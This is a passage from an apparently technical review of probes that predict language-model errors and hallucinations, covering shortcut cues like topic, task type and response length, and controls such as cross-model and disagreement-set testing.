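The probe would stay useful if future questions resembled the first dataset, but a list of error rates by topic would work just as well. Computing the AUROC separately for each topic reveals the problem without any new data. The probe gives every science answer one score and every history answer another, so the AUROC within each topic is 0.5.

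*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three such cues in question-answering datasets. One is the topic, as in the example. Another is the type of question, since a guess between two options has a 50% chance of being right. The third comes from incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to questions of this kind tend to be marked wrong.

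Seo and colleagues measure what the model's own state contributes by subtracting the performance that information about the question could achieve alone. If a detector scores 0.80 and the question information alone would score 0.72, the model's state adds 0.08. This difference may understate how well the state predicts errors by itself, because even a strong internal signal would add little if it mostly tracked the same difficult topics as the question information.

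### A cue from the type of task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task was a strong cue to unsupported content in RAGTruth, a set of language-model responses in which people marked such content. The models answered questions from supplied passages, summarised news, and described businesses from structured data. For LLaMA-2-7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained unsupported content, compared with about half of the other responses.

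The researchers wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and it scored an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that measures how much the model draws on the supplied text and on its own stored knowledge, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. A semantic entropy probe scored 0.714, and SAPLMA, an early detector trained on hidden features, scored 0.704.

They also scored each task separately. The table shows the results for the first version of ReDeEP and for a linear probe on the hidden features.

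| Task | Responses with unsupported content | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Describing businesses | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Summarising news | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Both detectors did better on the combined data than on any single task, as we would expect if they partly detect the task. ReDeEP did worse than guessing on business descriptions. The linear probe stayed above chance on every task, so task type doesn't explain its whole score. In a separate test, another linear probe identified the business descriptions perfectly from the last layer. Task type is therefore easy to extract from the features, although this alone doesn't prove that the detectors use it.

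Dubanowska and colleagues then applied detectors built on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The linear probe's score fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and SAPLMA's fell from 0.749 in their own tests to 0.552. ReDeEP scored 0.516. It trains no classifier, but it has settings to tune, and these also transferred badly. On Dolly, another dataset, ReDeEP with LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

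The linear probe's performance may have fallen less than reported. Its AUROCs for answering questions and summarising news equal its average recall over the two classes to four decimal places, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. An AUROC computed this way drops to about 0.5 whenever the probe gives nearly every response the same label, even if its scores still rank the responses well. SAPLMA's figures don't follow this pattern, so the evidence that its performance fell is stronger.

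Dubanowska and colleagues infer that the detectors use cues specific to a task or dataset. The separate results for each task support this, but the move from RAGTruth to SQuAD can't show which cues matter, because it changed several things at once. For example, people labelled the responses in RAGTruth, while a language model labelled those for SQuAD.

### A rule that uses only length

Response length can also be a surface cue. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find the step where a solution to a maths problem fails (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*). They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which write out long reasoning before answering.

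To find the failing step, the researchers cut each wrong solution off at many points and had the model complete it 4 to 16 times from each point. The failing step is the first one from which at most 10% of the new attempts succeed, provided the rate never rises above 10% afterwards. If the success rates at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 75%, 25%, 50%, 0% and 0%, the failing step is step 6.

Most failing steps came late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through the solution. The researchers therefore compared the probes with a rule that predicts the failing step by multiplying the last step's number by a constant. With a constant of 0.75, the rule predicts step 15 for any solution that ends at step 20. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step. The table shows hit rates for the smaller model.

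| Probes and test solutions | Probes | Length rule | Runs in which a probe beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to point to the failing step, new problems | 45–46% | 47% | 0 of 10 |
| Two other probes, new problems | 30–36% | 48% | 0 of 20 |
| The same two probes, all 818 solutions | 32–38% | 45% | 0 of 20 |

Of the two other probes, one learned the success rate at each step and the other learned whether the final answer was right. The last row covers 20 runs, five random seeds for each probe with each of two sets of input features. The rule and the probes made predictions about the same 818 solutions, and the researchers used other problems to choose the rule's constant. Some of the solutions were in the first probe's training data, which should have helped it, but both probes still did clearly worse than the rule in every run.

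The probe in the first row did slightly worse than the rule, but the difference was smaller than the sampling error. Averaging the predictions of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training setups, so the features may contain a little information beyond length.

Errors in the labels make it hard to say how much. With so few attempts per point, a recoverable solution can easily look hopeless. If 20% of independent attempts from some point would succeed, four attempts would all fail about 41% of the time, and eight about 17% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 solutions twice with different numbers of attempts, and 84 changed category. Also, for about half of all solutions, the stored features meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The researchers think the noisy labels matter more, but either problem could hide a signal that a better probe would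 find.

The automatic grader made a different kind of mistake, such as marking "true" wrong when the answer key said "yes". Correcting these mistakes changed the AUROC for predicting wrong final answers by at most 0.004.

That AUROC is more relevant to failure prediction than the search for the failing step is. On new problems, a probe trained on final answers reached 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance would count as evidence of information in the hidden features. They also removed the part of the probe's score that could be predicted from five variables, including length and difficulty. The AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, so these variables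 explain some but far from all of the probe's performance.

Another result suggests that the probe doesn't simply measure how close the model is to a right answer. Some wrong solutions had no failing step, because new attempts could still succeed from every tested point. With the larger model, solutions that had become hopeless scored higher than these in 76% of pairs, perhaps because they looked more finished once the model had settled on an answer. But another probe on the same features, trained partly on the success rates, gave the opposite order, so the pattern depends on the probe's training.

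### Medical questions with one change at a time

Moving to a new dataset usually changes the topic, the writing style and the origin of the wrong answers all at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate these changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong option. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient's question, clinical note and casual internet post.

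They asked four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether each answer was medically correct, and recorded the hidden features at the end of the prompt. They trained linear probes on 400 of the textbook-style questions and tested them on the other 100. Because the probes judge supplied answers, they may not work as well on the models' own mistakes.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. MMLU-medical and MedMCQA are two other sets of medical exam questions.

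| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | 0.775 |
| MedQA, patient's question | 0.728 |
| MedQA, internet post | 0.696 |
| MedQA, clinical note | 0.631 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 |
| MedMCQA, questions rewritten | 0.559 |
| MedMCQA, questions and answers rewritten | 0.727 |

Changing the writing style lowered the AUROC by an average of about 0.10. Training on some medical specialties and testing on others lowered it by only 0.03. On the new question sets, it fell by 0.12 for MMLU-medical and 0.21 for MedMCQA. The 0.10 figure may understate the effect of writing style because Mishra and colleagues used the test results to choose the best layer for each style. When they chose one layer using textbook questions alone, the average drop was 0.16.

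MedMCQA's questions are short, while MedQA's describe a patient at length. To test whether this format caused the fall in AUROC, the researchers had Claude turn 100 MedMCQA questions into patient descriptions and left the answers unchanged. The AUROC hardly changed, so question format doesn't explain the fall. By elimination, they suggest the cause is how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers.

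The last row of the table suggests another cause. When Claude also rewrote the answers, most of the lost performance returned. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and word count alone predicted which rewritten answers were right with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77, compared with 0.52 for the original MedMCQA answers. The probes may have learned this cue from the rewritten training data and been unable to use it on the original answers.

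Mishra and colleagues argue that the signal does not come from length, because probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers still scored 0.653. That is good evidence of some other signal, but the score is 0.12 lower than for rewritten answers. It is about the same as the 0.65 on MMLU-medical, so the drop on that set may come largely from the switch to original answers rather than from the new questions. The score on MedMCQA was lower, at 0.561, so the switch would explain only part of the drop there.

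The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels, and the average AUROC fell to 0.488. They take this to confirm that the original probes detect correctness. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any surface cue, so the AUROC of a probe that used only word count would also fall to near chance.

On 84 posts by real patients on an internet forum, the probes scored 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones. The best threshold was even less stable than the ranking. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patients' questions and 0.04 for internet posts, so a threshold set on one style could accept or reject almost everything in another.

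### Questions on which two models differ

There is also evidence that probes detect something about the model itself. On most new sets of factual questions, the question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues beat a classifier that used only the question text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe's AUROC was 0.12 higher (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21) than that of a classifier that used the words of the prompt and of the first 48 tokens of the response.

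A simple text classifier may miss cues that a language model's features contain. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, give an example from another field. They trained probes to rate language learners' proficiency from their essays. On collections of essays used in training, the probes' agreement with the official ratings averaged 0.587, where 1 is perfect, and beat a baseline built on text, sentence and word length by 0.141. On collections left out of training, agreement fell to 0.379 and the lead shrank to 0.043. They conclude that the probes had learned features of each collection, such as its topics and language, which the baseline did not measure.

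A stronger control is to predict one model's errors from another model's features. The second model can represent a question's topic and difficulty just as well, but it has no access to the first model's internal state. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a version of this test in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were trained to predict each other's success on exam questions. Given only the question, each model predicted the other's success about as well as its own, which suggests that neither had much information about its own correctness that the other lacked.

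In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can hide a real signal because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Suppose a probe perfectly predicts whether model B will answer correctly. If model A's results match B's on 80% of questions, the probe is also right about A on those questions, without using anything specific to A. It is wrong about A on every question where the two models differ.

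The researchers therefore trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. On every factual dataset, each model's own features predicted its success better than another model's features did. The advantage was about 5%. It appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that comes from recalling facts. On maths problems, a model's own features had no consistent advantage at any depth.

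This is the most direct evidence of a signal specific to the model, but the test may exaggerate the signal's size. If B's features contain a signal about B's own success, the probe learns to rely on it because the models usually agree, but that signal is misleading on every test question. A could therefore appear to have an advantage even without a signal of its own. An advantage in both directions still requires at least one model in each pair to have such a signal.

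Another useful control is to compare answers to the same question, which keeps topic and difficulty the same. The code detectors tested by Campos and colleagues did much worse under this control, though they stayed above chance. The answers can still differ in length and style, so this control doesn't rule out every surface cue.

Testing on disagreements takes many labels. If two models differ on 20% of questions, only 32 of 160 labelled test questions can be used. With 16 right and 16 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.10, which could easily hide an advantage as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found.
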